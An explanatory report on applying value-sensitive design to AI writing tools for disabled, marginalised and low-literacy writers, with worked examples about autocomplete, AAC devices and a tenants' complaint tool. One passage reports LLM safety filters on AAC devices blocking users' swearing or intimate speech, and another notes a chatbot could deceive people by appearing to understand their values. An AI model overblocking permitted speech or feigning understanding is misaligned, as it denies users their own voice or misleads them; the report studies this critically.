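# Value-Sensitive Design for AI Writing Tools Used by Disabled, Marginalised and Low-Literacy People

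## What is value-sensitive design, and which writers and tools are meant?

AI writing tools suggest, correct, rewrite or generate text that a person then uses as their own. Value-sensitive design (VSD) is a method for finding out what matters to the people a technology affects, and for building the technology accordingly. Suppose Ruth, who uses a wheelchair, is emailing a new employer about the height of her desk. She types "I should mention that I am", and her email program shows the suggestion "differently abled" in grey, which she could accept with one key press.

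The program is working as designed. It runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained to predict text, and it suggested the phrase because many people have written it in that position. Most of them probably meant it kindly. But Ruth calls herself disabled and dislikes the phrase, so she has to reject a description of herself to finish a sentence about a desk. An engineer who scores the program on how often it guesses the next word will count this as one miss, the same as guessing "Tuesday" for "Thursday", but VSD is for design teams who suspect that the two mistakes are different.

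### The method

Batya Friedman, an information scientist, and Peter Kahn, a psychologist, started VSD, which grew out of their work in the early 1990s on human responsibility for what computers do. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) dates the method itself to the mid-1990s. In 1999 Friedman and Kahn joined the computer scientist Alan Borning at the University of Washington and founded a VSD laboratory. Designers have since applied VSD to web browsers, implanted medical devices and information systems for countries recovering from mass violence.

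*Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, by Friedman, Kahn and Borning, defines a value as "what a person or group of people consider important in life", with examples that include friendship, clean air and morning tea. Critics have called this wording vague. By 2017 Friedman and her co-authors had added a focus on ethics and morality. The earlier chapter also lists thirteen values that computer systems often affect. Of these, autonomy, identity, privacy, courtesy and freedom from bias bear directly on Ruth's email. Being understood is an odd omission from a writer's point of view, but the chapter offers the list as a prompt, not as a complete list.

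VSD is based on the claim that a technology's features make some values easier to live by and others harder, though its actual effect also depends on who uses it and for what. For example, a shared calendar that shows everybody's appointments makes colleagues accountable to each other but makes privacy difficult. VSD tries to catch such effects early through three kinds of investigation, which a team repeats and uses to inform one another. In conceptual investigations, the team asks who is affected, which values are at stake and what those values mean. In empirical investigations, it studies the people affected, using any social science method. In technical investigations, it examines how existing designs affect a value or builds a new design that supports it.

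An early project on browser cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer, shows the cycle. Friedman and others, including the computer scientist Edward Felten, began by breaking informed consent into five criteria: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement. They then checked five years of Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer releases against those criteria. Some things had improved, but in 1999 both browsers still accepted every cookie by default, just as in 1995. So the team redesigned the open-source browser Mozilla to show a coloured entry in a sidebar each time a site set a cookie, with details one click away. When they tried the design with users, they learned that people who face too many requests for consent stop paying attention and click through them, which the conceptual work had missed. The team therefore added a sixth criterion,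 minimal distraction, to its definition of consent.

### The same steps on an email autocomplete

Nobody needs a laboratory to see how this would go for Ruth's email program. The conceptual work starts with a list of people. Friedman and colleagues, in the 2017 survey, call those who interact with a system direct stakeholders, and those whom it affects although they rarely or never use it indirect stakeholders. Ruth is a direct stakeholder, and her new manager, who reads the email, is an indirect one. So is a disabled colleague whom somebody else describes in a message with the program's help. (The earlier chapter counts anyone who handles a system's output as a direct stakeholder, which would move the manager across. The later definition suits writing tools better, because the reader of a letter has no hand on the controls.)

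Indirect stakeholders are easy to forget. When Kahn and colleagues tested large screens that showed office workers a live view of a public plaza, they realised that the people crossing the plaza had a stake too. They surveyed 750 of them and interviewed 30 at length. More women than men objected to appearing on the screens, which a study of the office workers' wellbeing could not have shown. Since almost anyone can count as an indirect stakeholder, Friedman and colleagues advise giving priority to people a system affects strongly and to large groups it affects somewhat.

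Next, the team has to say what its values mean. The chapter defines autonomy, for example, as people's ability to decide, plan and act in ways they believe will help them reach their goals. The team still has to decide whether Ruth has autonomy if she can ignore the suggestion, or only if she can stop it from coming back. Because the answer determines what the team will build, it is better to argue about it before anyone writes code.

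The empirical work would then involve Ruth and people unlike her. Researchers could use interviews, among other methods, to study questions such as whether what people say matches what they do. Autocomplete logs can mislead them here. If Ruth is tired and leaves "differently abled" in her text, the program logs an acceptance, and a team that treats acceptances as preferences will conclude that she likes the phrase.

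For the technical work, the team would first check whether the existing program suggests words for a person's body or identity as readily as it suggests "Kind regards", whether refusing a suggestion changes anything, and whether the feature is on by default. The team would then build alternatives, such as a list of phrases that Ruth never wants to see, or a rule that stops the program from making suggestions after "I am". Judging by the cookie project, a box that asks for approval before every sensitive word would be a mistake, because Ruth would be clicking it away within days.

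She may also want things that conflict. If typing tires her, she may want the program to finish her sentences but still want them to sound like her. VSD calls such a conflict a value tension. It can arise within one person, between two people, or between a person and an institution. Friedman and colleagues recommend treating most tensions as constraints to design within, but they acknowledge that a design that serves one value sometimes damages another.

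### Five kinds of tool

Autocomplete is the smallest of these tools. In *A Design Space for Intelligent and Interactive Writing Assistants*, Lee, Gero and colleagues (2024) reviewed 115 papers and sorted writing assistants along 35 dimensions. The three most relevant to control are who takes the initiative, how the writer steers the system, and how its output gets into the text. The tools that matter for disabled, marginalised and low-literacy writers compare roughly as follows on these three dimensions.

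| Kind of tool | What it does | Who usually starts it | What the writer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inline suggestion | Offers the next words during typing | The program | Whether to take each offer |
| Correction | Marks spelling, grammar or wording and proposes a replacement | The program | Whether to accept each change, unless the program makes it unasked |
| Rewriting | Recasts a passage in another tone, length or reading level | The writer | Which passage, and in what direction |
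| Full drafting | Produces a whole text from a short instruction | The writer | The instruction, and any edits afterwards |
| Phrase generation for AAC | Turns a few words, symbols or the conversation so far into phrases that a device can speak | Either | Which phrase to speak, often while someone waits |

Augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) refers to the methods and devices that people use when they cannot rely on speech. AAC is hard to place in the research on writing tools. Lee and colleagues exclude text-entry tools such as speech-to-text because they want to study help with the thinking part of writing. That boundary is sensible for people who can type quickly, but for someone who selects letters one at a time with their eyes, a predicted phrase helps with both entering text and composing it.

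The right-hand column also makes the tools look somewhat better than they are, because each of those decisions assumes a writer who can read and judge the output. How much control a tool leaves depends on the writer as much as on the tool. A confident reader can strike out anything she dislikes in a full draft, but a man who cannot read the draft can only choose whether to send it.

### The writers

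Disabled people are the largest group by the official numbers. The World Health Organization's *Disability* (2023) estimates that 1.3 billion people, or 16% of the world's population, have a significant disability. That figure covers every kind of disability, so it is a poor guide to how many people find writing hard. WHO's *Disability and health* describes disability as the result of a health condition interacting with personal and environmental factors, including negative attitudes and inaccessible buildings. An email program that keeps suggesting the wrong words would also be an environmental factor.

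This report chose the word "disabled", and a writing tool also has to choose a term. Ruth's objection to "differently abled" is common. The United Nations Office at Geneva's *Disability-Inclusive Language Guidelines* (2021) class it as a condescending euphemism and a way to avoid talking about disability, and repeat advocates' point that everybody is differently abled. In The Mighty's *Don't Call Disabled People 'Differently Abled'* (2022), a disabled writer lists it with "special needs" and "handicapable" and expects all the terms on the list to annoy disabled readers.

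Beyond that, the guides disagree about whether to write "disabled people" or "people with disabilities". The United Nations Office at Geneva recommends "persons with disabilities" and lists "disabled person" as language to avoid, while noting that some countries prefer it. The National Center on Disability and Journalism's *Disability Language Style Guide* (2021), written for American reporters, also used to recommend putting the person first. Its editors dropped that default after many disabled people objected, and now tell reporters to ask people what they prefer. Poynter (2021), a journalism institute, reported that the revised guide acknowledges that many in the disability community prefer "disabled person". This report uses "disabled people" as its default, though some of the people it describes would refuse the term. For a designer, the disagreement is an example of a value tension.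 If Ruth's new employer were a UN office, a correction tool that enforced the house style would remove the word she had chosen for herself.

Low-literacy users are adults who, for whatever reason, read or write with great difficulty or not at all. Their number depends on how literacy is defined. Our World in Data's *Literacy rates among adults* (2026) explains that UNESCO, the UN's education agency, counts people aged 15 or over as literate if they can read and write a simple sentence about their daily life, which takes far less skill than filling out a job application. By this measure, 88% of adults were literate in 2024, up from 86% in 2015, according to the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026); in sub-Saharan Africa the figure was 69%. UN DESA's *Advancing inclusive education in a digital world* puts the number without basic literacy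 at 739 million, two-thirds of them women.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, tests people aged 16 to 65 on more demanding tasks. The OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?* reports that 31% of adults scored at or below Level 1 in literacy, numeracy or both in 2023. For literacy alone, the share is about one in four, according to Meierkord's *Unequal Skills Unequal Lives* (2025), which uses the same survey. Adults at Level 1 can understand short texts and organised lists when the information is clearly indicated, according to the OECD's *Survey of Adult Skills 2023* (2024), and those below it can manage short, simple sentences at best. The literacy test covers understanding and evaluating texts, but not composing them. The other survey does cover writing, but only a single sentence, so we can't tell from either how many adults would struggle to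 write Ruth's email.

Designers easily mistake dyslexia and writing in a second language for low literacy. Dyslexia is a lasting difficulty with reading and spelling words. It can leave an adult with low literacy, but many dyslexic people read demanding material and hold degrees. In the OECD survey, interviewers gave a short questionnaire in 43 languages to people who could not take the full assessment because of a language barrier. The survey's method placed almost all of them at the bottom of the skills scale, yet 31% had a post-secondary qualification or higher. An engineer who recently moved to another country may need help with idiom, but she does not need anyone to simplify her ideas.

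Writing in a dialect is different from having difficulty with writing. African American Vernacular English (AAVE), which many Black Americans speak, has its own consistent grammar. In AAVE, "she be working" means that she works regularly, not that she is working at this moment, so a correction tool that changes it to "she is working" introduces an error. This report includes AAVE speakers because many readers and tools treat their grammar as a mistake. It includes other marginalised groups because of what tools assume or write about them.

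These groups overlap, so their sizes can't be added to give a total. A Black American man who loses his speech after a stroke may rely on an AAC device, think in AAVE and have difficulty reading print. Friedman and colleagues point out that one person can belong to several stakeholder groups. They are wary of personas, which are invented users meant to represent a market segment, partly for this reason and partly because personas tend towards stereotype.

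### Two kinds of harm

A tool can fail these writers in two ways, which call for different tests. One is representational harm, which means depicting a group in a demeaning or stereotyped way, or erasing it. For example, Ruth's manager starts a note introducing her to the team, and the program suggests "Despite suffering from". The UN guidelines reject "suffers from" because it implies constant pain and a poor quality of life. Ruth never used the program, and her manager may have found the suggestion useful.

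Quality-of-service harm occurs when a product works less well for one group than for another. For example, an autocomplete trained almost entirely on standard English would correctly guess an AAVE speaker's next word less often and so save her less typing, even if it never produced an offensive phrase. A team can find this harm by measuring accuracy separately for each group, since an average over all users would not show the difference. Measuring accuracy would not catch "Despite suffering from", because a model can offer that phrase precisely when it predicts accurately what people tend to write. Somebody has to read the suggestions, and it helps if that person belongs to the group being described.

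## Where has value-sensitive design been applied to language technology, and what are the objections to it?

Researchers have applied VSD to language datasets, software that monitors Wikipedia, chatbots and the safety filters on language models. Only one of these projects deployed a new system, which recommended new members to groups of Wikipedia editors. Anyone who wants to apply VSD to Ruth's email program therefore has to reason from related cases.

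### Data statements

A model that suggests "Despite suffering from" learned the phrase from people's writing, and the engineers who build on the model often don't know whose. In *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, Bender and Friedman (2018) proposed that every language dataset come with a data statement describing whose language it contains and how its makers chose and labelled it. They name value-sensitive design as their method.

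The original form has nine parts. In the part on speakers, the dataset's makers give age, gender, race or ethnicity, native language and socioeconomic status, and say whether any of the speech is disordered. In the part on language, they give a description as specific as "English as spoken in Palo Alto, California". Surveys of two conferences, in 2009 and 2015, had found that between 33% and 81% of papers did not name the language they studied. In those papers, the language always appeared to be English.

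For their conceptual investigation, Bender and Friedman defined bias as systematic and unfair discrimination, which can emerge when people use a system on a population its designers did not have in mind. They then wrote value scenarios, which are short stories about a technology in wide use. In one, a hospital in Abuja adopts an American program that looks for outbreaks of disease in local tweets. One component learned to recognise English from edited American and British text, so it discards most of the Nigerian tweets as "not English", and doctors order unnecessary tests as a result. With a data statement for that component, the hospital could have spotted the mismatch before installing the program. In another scenario, a professional association makes data statements compulsory and rejects papers with missing or inadequate ones before review, which reduces the number of papers from under-represented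 regions. Bender and Friedman therefore advised the field to use data statements widely before standardising them.

Their technical investigation was small. They wrote statements for two existing datasets, one of hate speech on Twitter and one of interviews with staff of the international tribunal for Rwanda.

*Data Statements* (McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman, 2024) describes later empirical work at a three-day online workshop in May 2020, where 38 practitioners from 16 countries drafted statements for 29 datasets and interviewed one another about them. The drafts showed where the form did not fit. For example, its makers had intended "recording quality" for microphones and cameras, but participants used it to report errors from scanning printed text, so it became "capture quality". After comparing the result with a similar form called datasheets for datasets, McMillan-Major and colleagues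 settled on fifteen parts and a written guide. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, recommended data statements as one of three options for papers in its datasets track in 2021 and 2022.

So this project carried out all three investigations, and the form changed as a result. But the workshop included only one group of stakeholders, the people who make datasets. It did not include AAVE speakers or disabled writers, who could have said how they would want a dataset to describe their language. The form also suits deliberately assembled collections better than text taken from the web, where LLMs get much of their training data. Bender and Friedman accept that precise demographic information may not exist for web text. The makers of Ruth's email program could learn from a statement that nobody knows how many disabled people wrote the text behind it, but this would not remove the phrase.

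### Two Wikipedia projects

Wikipedia's volunteers have more say over their software than most users do, which makes Wikipedia a good place to try VSD. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Value-Sensitive Algorithm Design*, adapted the method to algorithms and tested it on WikiProjects, groups of volunteers who improve Wikipedia's coverage of a topic such as military history. Many groups were short of active members, and the team wanted to build a program to find new ones.

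The researchers first put questions to 23 groups, and 59 members from 17 of them replied. Organisers liked the idea of recommendations but wanted to send the invitations themselves. One wrote that the point was not "to coldly spam invites by algorithm". They also tended to prefer experienced editors, while Wikipedia as a whole badly needs to keep its beginners. The team therefore ruled out automatic invitations and ranked beginners separately so that experienced editors would not crowd them out.

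Zhu and colleagues then ran four algorithms side by side and delivered four batches of names over six months. After the first batch, organisers complained that some of the recommended editors had histories of vandalism and that the explanations didn't help. The team added a filter, rewrote the explanations and withdrew two algorithms, later restoring one. In total, 16 organisers received 385 recommendations and sent 100 invitations. They invited 32% of the beginners and 34% of the experienced editors. The organisers gave the highest ratings to a simple algorithm that counted a person's recent edits on the group's topic.

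This is the fullest application of the three, with a conceptual account of what each group wanted, a survey, and a working tool that changed after complaints. It is weaker as evidence for VSD itself, because the experiment compared editors who received different kinds of invitation or none, rather than comparing a tool built with VSD to one built without it.

The same research group then studied ORES, a service that has scored Wikipedia edits since 2015 for how likely they are to damage an article. Other programs use the scores to help volunteers find vandalism. For *Keeping Community in the Loop* (2020), Smith, Yu and colleagues interviewed 16 people who built, used or studied ORES. Five values came up across the groups: saving effort, keeping human judgement as the final authority, supporting different ways of working, engaging positively with diverse editors, and establishing trust in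 both people and algorithms. The team made 25 recommendations but did not redesign ORES. In the blog post *Get More Citations by Keeping Graduate Students Off Reddit* (2020), the GroupLens lab described the study as the first of the method's three steps.

The interviews are most useful where the values conflict. Aaron Halfaker, who created ORES and was an author of the study, had decided that it should score edits without using the warnings an editor had received, which he called "rap sheets". Including them would have made the scores more accurate, and he estimated that leaving them out almost doubled the work of the people who check edits. Designers of writing tools face a similar choice. An email program could probably predict Ruth's next word better if it inferred from her old messages that she is disabled, but she might prefer worse predictions to having it do so.

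Smith and colleagues were surprised to find no obvious conflict between stakeholder groups. This finding warrants some caution because newcomers, who have the most to lose when software wrongly flags their work, were especially hard to recruit.

A conflict appeared three years later, in September 2023, when the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia's servers, was moving towards a newer model that predicts whether other editors will undo a change. Halfaker objected on a mailing list that an undone edit is poor evidence of vandalism, and that the older models had distinguished deliberate damage from honest mistakes. Chris, replying for the foundation's machine-learning team, said that years of work on separate models had covered only about 33 of 330 wikis, and that building one per wiki for every new feature would eventually mean more than 3,000 models, too many for a small team to maintain.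 The new model could serve every language. The old ones remained available, and a Wikimedia Phabricator task, *Add revertrisk-language-agnostic to RecentChanges filters*, proposed offering both kinds of score side by side. The five values do not rank the fair treatment of newcomers that Halfaker was defending above or below the engineers' concern for serving small language communities.

### Chatbots and safety filters

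Chatbots are closer to writing tools. *The Value-Sensitive Conversational Agent Co-Design Framework* (Sadek, Calvo and Mougenot, 2023) is meant to help developers design chatbots and voice assistants with the people affected. Both groups complete three activities, each of which produces a record of the stakeholders' values that engineers can build from. The framework includes these records because engineers often cannot tell what to do with the results of a design workshop and come to see them as extra work. The accompanying kit contains a guidebook, canvases to fill in, information sheets and decks of blank cards.

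The 2023 version covers the conceptual work and how the kit was built. It proposes a later evaluation that would interview workshop participants and survey people who would use the resulting chatbot. Sadek and colleagues published the framework in a journal in August 2025, and a public website, *Design Conversational AI that Aligns with People's Values*, presents the kit to designers. For a related paper, *Guidelines for integrating value sensitive design in responsible AI toolkits*, Sadek, Constantinides and colleagues held four workshops with 17 early-career AI researchers to connect VSD with existing guides to responsible AI. As in the data-statements workshop, the participants were people who make the technology.

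*Beyond Safety*, a position paper from Google Research by Fiannaca, Bennett and colleagues, comes closest to addressing the writers this report covers. It examines what happens when an AAC device uses an LLM to complete sentences and the model filters offensive language. The team had observed AAC users running into filters when they tried to swear, talk about smoking or say something intimate to a partner, all of which people who speak aloud can do freely. An interview study they cite found that people with ALS, a disease that progressively takes away movement and speech, put authentic self-expression among their top values and would do extra work to achieve it.

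Giving AAC users a model with fewer restrictions would compromise their privacy, since they would have to disclose a disability to get it. Fiannaca and colleagues therefore prefer a setting that each individual controls. The makers of a public chatbot could keep the filter strict, while the makers of an AAC device could let the person speaking control it. Fiannaca and colleagues argue that disabled people should be free to weigh the risk of causing offence for themselves, and that making the choice for them continues a long history of treating them as children. The argument is persuasive for swearing but less complete for abuse, where the listener is an indirect stakeholder who also bears the risk. The paper is conceptual, drawing on the team's own research to propose a technical change. Its latest references are from September 2022, and it does not report that any product changed.

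Recent studies mostly use VSD to organise questions about existing chatbots. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) asked people about system prompts, the hidden instructions a company gives a chatbot before a conversation begins. Participants chose up to five important values from a list of thirteen for each of three topics, and later rated all thirteen. *LLM Use for Mental Health* (2025) uses VSD to analyse what people write on social media about turning to chatbots for support. Both are empirical investigations, and neither tests a new design. *AI and My Values* (2026), a related study not framed as VSD, asked people to judge how well a chatbot could extract, act out and explain their values from casual conversation. The researchers warn that a system with this skill could deceive people by appearing to understand them.

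### Do lists of values prejudge the answer?

Christopher Le Dantec and colleagues objected in 2009 that a researcher who arrives with a list of values is likely to find those values and may miss others that matter locally. In 2012 Alan Borning, one of VSD's founders, and the computer scientist Michael Muller similarly criticised the claim that some values are universal. According to Smith and colleagues, Borning and Muller wanted empirical research to establish who holds a value, in what setting and for what purpose, and to look for values that earlier publications had missed. They also wanted researchers to be more modest about how far their findings extend.

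The ORES interviews support them. Saving effort was one of the five shared values, but it isn't listed separately among the thirteen in Friedman's chapter. For somebody who types with their eyes, it may matter most. The same value can also lead to opposite designs in different places. Fiannaca and colleagues report that blind Americans from minority backgrounds did not want software to guess the gender of people in pictures, because it might misgender them. Blind women in India wanted it to identify the apparent gender of bystanders, because approaching an unknown man for help could be unsafe or break a taboo.

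Friedman and her co-authors reply that the list is a prompt, and that designers should add to it. A prompt can help, because few people asked what they value in autocomplete will think to mention informed consent, though they may care about it once somebody explains what the program does with their messages. Borning and Muller themselves allow for lists, provided that these grow out of case studies from many cultures. But a prompt easily turns into a questionnaire. *Who Controls the Conversation?* still offered participants the standard thirteen values in 2026, and although it asked them to explain their choices, its ratings cannot measure a value that is missing from the form. Sadek and colleagues favour a bottom-up approach, and *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations* (2025) proposes a bottom-up framework for AI alignment. For a writing tool, it is probably safer to ask open questions first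 and show the list afterwards.

### How should a team choose between values?

VSD originally defined a value as anything a person considers important. The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits objected in 2011 that this definition mixes up moral values with mere preferences. If Ruth finds "differently abled" demeaning and her manager thinks "disabled" sounds harsh, both views count as values, and a design team that follows the definition has no principled reason to side with Ruth. Zhu and colleagues show how easily the distinction is lost, since they adopt the definition and then say that they use "value" interchangeably with motivations, perspectives, needs and interests. That did little harm when the question was whom to invite to a WikiProject, but it would matter more if some users preferred never to see a stigmatised dialect in a business letter.

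Naomi Jacobs and Alina Huldtgren raised the same objection in *Why Value Sensitive Design Needs Ethical Commitments*. Huldtgren had co-written a later edition of Friedman's founding chapter, so the criticism came partly from within VSD. They argued that designers should combine VSD with an ethical theory, and recommended a mid-level one, whose principles a team can apply without first settling the deepest questions in moral philosophy.

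Friedman and David Hendry answered part of this in their 2019 book, *Value Sensitive Design*, where they commit the method to human wellbeing, justice and dignity. That commitment is enough to decide Ruth's case, since the words describe her and the dignity at stake is hers. It helps less with the dispute over Wikipedia's models, where both sides could appeal to justice.

VSD also handles disagreement with a procedure called value dams and flows. The team first removes any option to which even a small share of stakeholders strongly objects (the dams), then favours the remaining options that many stakeholders find appealing (the flows). Zhu's team used a version of it to reject automatic invitations, and Fiannaca and colleagues recommend it for safety filters. The procedure protects minorities well when they are the group at risk. If a few disabled writers strongly object to "differently abled",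 the team drops the phrase, however many other people like it. But the same rule can also enforce prejudice. A few managers who strongly object to AAVE in work emails could block an option that lets AAVE speakers write as they speak. The team therefore has to decide which objections count, and to do that it needs the ethical commitments that VSD's critics asked for.

VSD is also harder to apply to AI because the effects of a design change are less predictable. The team that redesigned Mozilla's cookie controls could change a default and know what the browser would then do. *LLM Use for Mental Health* contrasts such software with LLMs, which represent values only as probabilities learned from data. A rule can block the exact words "differently abled", but the model may then offer "specially challenged". The philosophers Steven Umbrello and Ibo van de Poel therefore proposed that designers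 applying VSD to AI turn values into explicit requirements, keep monitoring the system after release, and redesign it if unwanted values appear. This is a sensible reply, though it means paying for VSD for as long as the system is in use.

### Who decides?

VSD asks designers to find out what people value, but the designers still choose whom to ask, what the answers mean and what to build. Supporters of design justice, a movement whose best-known account is Sasha Costanza-Chock's 2020 book, consider this the central problem. They want the people a design affects, especially those whom existing designs serve badly, to lead the work or share in it. Disability justice, which disabled activists of colour and queer disabled activists began to develop in the United States in the 2000s, also calls for leadership by those most affected, and it insists that disability cannot be separated from race,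 class and gender. Under either approach, a panel of white, well-paid AAC users could not represent the Black American man who lost his speech after a stroke.

McDonald, Massey and Hamidi, in *AI-Enhanced Adaptive Assistive Technologies*, apply design justice to tools that adapt to a disabled person's behaviour. They criticise exercises in which designers wear a blindfold or sit in a wheelchair to learn what disability is like, because the designers tend to notice their own discomfort, which ends with the exercise. They favour working alongside disabled people to learn what trade-offs they would accept. The team made sets of cards for this purpose, showing kinds of data, such as typing data and search queries, and parties who might receive the data, such as employers and insurers. Older adults with essential tremor, which makes the hands shake, used the cards to discuss who should see which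 data.

In their next study, however, McDonald and colleagues gave the cards to international students of AI, on the theory that people who depend on language software and hold insecure visas might understand the older adults' position. They wanted to educate designers as well as consult users, because designers in industry often never meet users and receive only a researcher's summary. But the choice shows how quickly even a project committed to shared design can end up consulting other people instead of the intended users, in this case older adults.

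VSD allows a team to hand over decisions, as its defenders can point out. Zhu's organisers kept the power to invite or ignore anyone, and Smith's team posted its draft for Wikipedia editors to correct. But the method doesn't require a team to do this, and the later history of ORES suggests that this matters. Interviewees wanted humans to make the final decision on edits, but the foundation's engineers chose which models to develop. The engineers did offer to host models that communities made themselves, subject to conditions they were still working out. Researchers have also built *ORES-Inspect*, a web tool that editors can use to audit the model's performance. These arrangements let volunteers do more than answer interview questions, although most of them lack the skills to make a model.

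### Ruth's email program under two other methods

Participatory design and ability-based design are the most obvious alternatives to VSD for a writing tool. Participatory design developed in Scandinavia in the 1970s, where researchers worked with trade unions to give workers influence over the computer systems their employers were introducing. Jacob Wobbrock and colleagues proposed ability-based design around 2011, on the principle that a system should adapt to what a person can do, instead of requiring the person to adapt or buy a special device.

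An ability-based team would start by measuring how Ruth types. If it found that she makes more errors after lunch, it might build a program that offers longer suggestions at that time, with a larger area to tap. She would not have to declare a disability or search through the settings. This approach deals with her tiredness better than a discussion of values would, but it has no obvious way to discover that she hates "differently abled", especially if she accepts the phrase when she is tired. It also depends on close observation, and McDonald and colleagues warn that typing data could reveal an impairment to an employer or insurer. Ruth is writing to her employer. A VSD team would be more likely to ask where those measurements go.

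In participatory design, Ruth and other disabled writers would help to design the program from the start, with some say over the result. They might want no suggestions at all in messages about their bodies, or a shared list of phrases that disabled users maintain and the company has to respect. A team that only interviews people about a planned feature is less likely to hear this, because it has already decided to build one. But a workshop of writers could easily overlook the colleague whom somebody else describes with the program's help. VSD has an advantage there because its practitioners routinely list indirect stakeholders.

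The methods can be combined. Zhu and colleagues drew on both participatory design and VSD, and a team could use measurements to adjust the size of Ruth's suggestions while leaving their wording to her. Combining methods takes more work, and that work falls partly on disabled people, who have to give up their time and explain themselves to strangers.

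## How can designers learn what these writers value?

Designers learn what people value by asking them questions, watching them work and showing them things to react to. The standard methods are designed for participants who can read a form, talk at an ordinary speed and answer for themselves.

An invented example shows where these assumptions fail. A tenants' charity wants to build a tool that turns what tenants say, type or photograph into a letter of complaint to their landlord. It hopes to consult three tenants. Leon is a Black American who lost his speech after a stroke. He selects letters with his eyes at about two words a minute, and he reads print slowly. Joan talks fluently but cannot read. Peter has Down syndrome, and his mother answers whenever anyone asks him a question.

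Leon could produce 120 words in an hour-long interview, which is slow even for an AAC user. *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who type to speak usually manage 12 to 18 words a minute, compared with 125 to 185 in ordinary speech.

### Who the tool affects

The charity would start with a stakeholder analysis. Friedman and colleagues advise a team to name as many affected groups as it can, define each one, write down how the technology could help or harm that group, and work out which value each harm affects. The team then checks the list with the people on it and gives a reason for any group it leaves out. A first list for the complaint tool might look like this.

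| Stakeholder | Kind | Possible benefit | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants such as Leon, Joan and Peter | Direct | A repair, for less work | A letter they cannot check |
| Relatives and carers who operate the tool | Direct | Fewer evenings spent on letters | Blame for what a letter says |
| The charity's advisers | Direct | Time to help more tenants | Responsibility for drafts they did not write |
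| The housing officer who reads the letters | Indirect | Clearer complaints | Far more of them |
| Other people in the home | Indirect | The same repair | Strangers reading about their health |
| Tenants who complain without the tool | Indirect | Pressure on a bad landlord | A longer wait behind more polished letters |

If the charity draws up this list alone, it will probably forget somebody, so it should go through the list with tenants. Joan would need to hear it read aloud, perhaps with a photograph for each group. The charity should also speak to tenants and landlords separately. Friedman and colleagues warn that people with little power need a way to contribute with as little risk as possible, and Leon has good reason not to criticise his landlord to his face.

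### Stories, cards and drawings

Value scenarios, like the one about the hospital in Abuja, can also show a technology's long-term effects and its effects on people who never chose it. In one that Friedman and colleagues reprint, a father secretly installs an app that lets him read his teenage son's messages. He finds it comforting, and he also learns a good deal about his son's best friend, whose parents know nothing about the app. When his son catches him, he loses the boy's trust. An invented scenario for the complaint tool could go as follows.

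> Two years after the launch, most tenants in the city complain through the tool. Leon takes two minutes to enter "heat be off nights". The tool writes a page of formal English that begins "My heating is currently off". Leon is tired, so his sister checks the letter. She adds that he cannot cope alone, because she worries about him and thinks this will hurry the landlord, then sends the letter. The housing office now gets four times as many letters, all in the same polite style, and can no longer tell which are urgent. Three weeks later an inspector visits in the afternoon, finds the heat working and closes the complaint. The remark about coping stays in Leon's file, and somebody brings it up when he asks to renew his lease.

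In AAVE, "heat be off nights" means that the heat regularly goes off at night, so the tool removed the one fact the inspector needed. The scenario also contains two value tensions. The first is between Leon's wish to save effort and his wish to control what he says, because he has to check every sentence the tool adds. The second is between Leon's privacy and his sister's concern for his safety. She may be right that her sentence would speed up the repair.

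Stakeholders can also write the scenarios, and may raise things that a designer working alone could easily miss. Friedman and colleagues describe how Jill Woelfer and colleagues asked homeless young people for stories about how a phone might keep someone safe. One woman wrote that a "weirdo" is less likely to pick up a hitchhiker who is holding a phone to her ear, even if the phone doesn't work. A man wrote that calling the police about a crime could get you beaten up for snitching.

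Leon would need more than an hour to write a story as long as the one above, and Joan could not write one at all. The team could instead read out a story and ask what is wrong with it, or what would happen next. When McDonald and colleagues asked older adults with tremor about typing data, they similarly described each situation aloud and showed a video of it. The drawback is that participants respond to the researchers' worries before they mention their own.

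Envisioning Cards are a pack of 32 cards made for VSD. Each has a title and a picture on one side and a short design activity on the other. The cards fall into four categories: stakeholders, time, values and pervasiveness. In a workshop described in TH Köln's *Design Methodology*, each group picked at least one card per category from the shuffled pack, applied the cards to its own design and then drew the result without words. The organisers reported lively arguments, especially over the drawings. A card about reappropriation might lead the charity to ask what else a landlord could do with a file of complaints.

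Drawings can reveal what people wouldn't think to say. When Friedman and others asked people to draw a secure web connection, one drew information protected as it travelled and another drew a box around a protected place. Drawing suits Joan if somebody reads the cards to her, but not Leon, who could more easily choose between other people's pictures.

### Interviews and consent

In a semi-structured interview, the researcher brings a list of questions but also follows up on whatever the participant raises. Friedman and colleagues suggest asking whether a feature is "all right or not all right", then asking why more than once. In their example, an older person objects to a camera at home. When asked why, she says she doesn't mind her family knowing that she has visitors, but she doesn't want them to know who the visitors are. When asked why again, she says she may have a new friend, who is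 none of their business. Friedman and colleagues also advise asking about a concrete situation, because few people can say much in answer to "What is privacy?"

Leon can answer "all right or not all right" with a glance. His reasons tell the team most about his values, but each one takes him half an hour to explain. Some researchers therefore interview AAC users in writing over several days, so that participants can answer when they have the energy. Others split the interview into several sessions. Either way, if the fee is flat, people who type more slowly earn less per hour. In *Me, Myself, and My Voice*, for example, Weinberg, Hong and colleagues (2026) paid AAC users five dollars each to complete a survey.

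In written interviews, however, the researcher cannot see who is typing, which would make matters worse for Peter. He might do better in person, where the researcher could show him pictures of two characters with opposite opinions about the tool and he could point to the one he agrees with. His mother could give her own interview in another room.

Joan's difficulty starts with the consent form. Comprehension is one of the criteria for consent in Friedman's cookie project, so a signature from someone who cannot read the form isn't enough. For oral consent, a researcher would explain the study aloud in short pieces, ask Joan to say in her own words what will happen to the recording, and then record her agreement. If Peter's mother signs for him, the team still has to ask Peter, and to stop if he seems unwilling.

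### Watching, diaries and prototypes

People often can't describe what they do while they write, so researchers also watch them. A researcher who spent a few evenings in Leon's flat would see that his sister checks his letters, which he might not think to mention. But a long letter takes him hours, a visitor slows him down further, and what he writes is private.

In a diary study, participants make a note each time they use the tool, so no researcher has to visit. But each note means more typing for Leon, and Joan would have to record hers as speech. If Peter's mother kept his diary, it would describe her experience rather than his.

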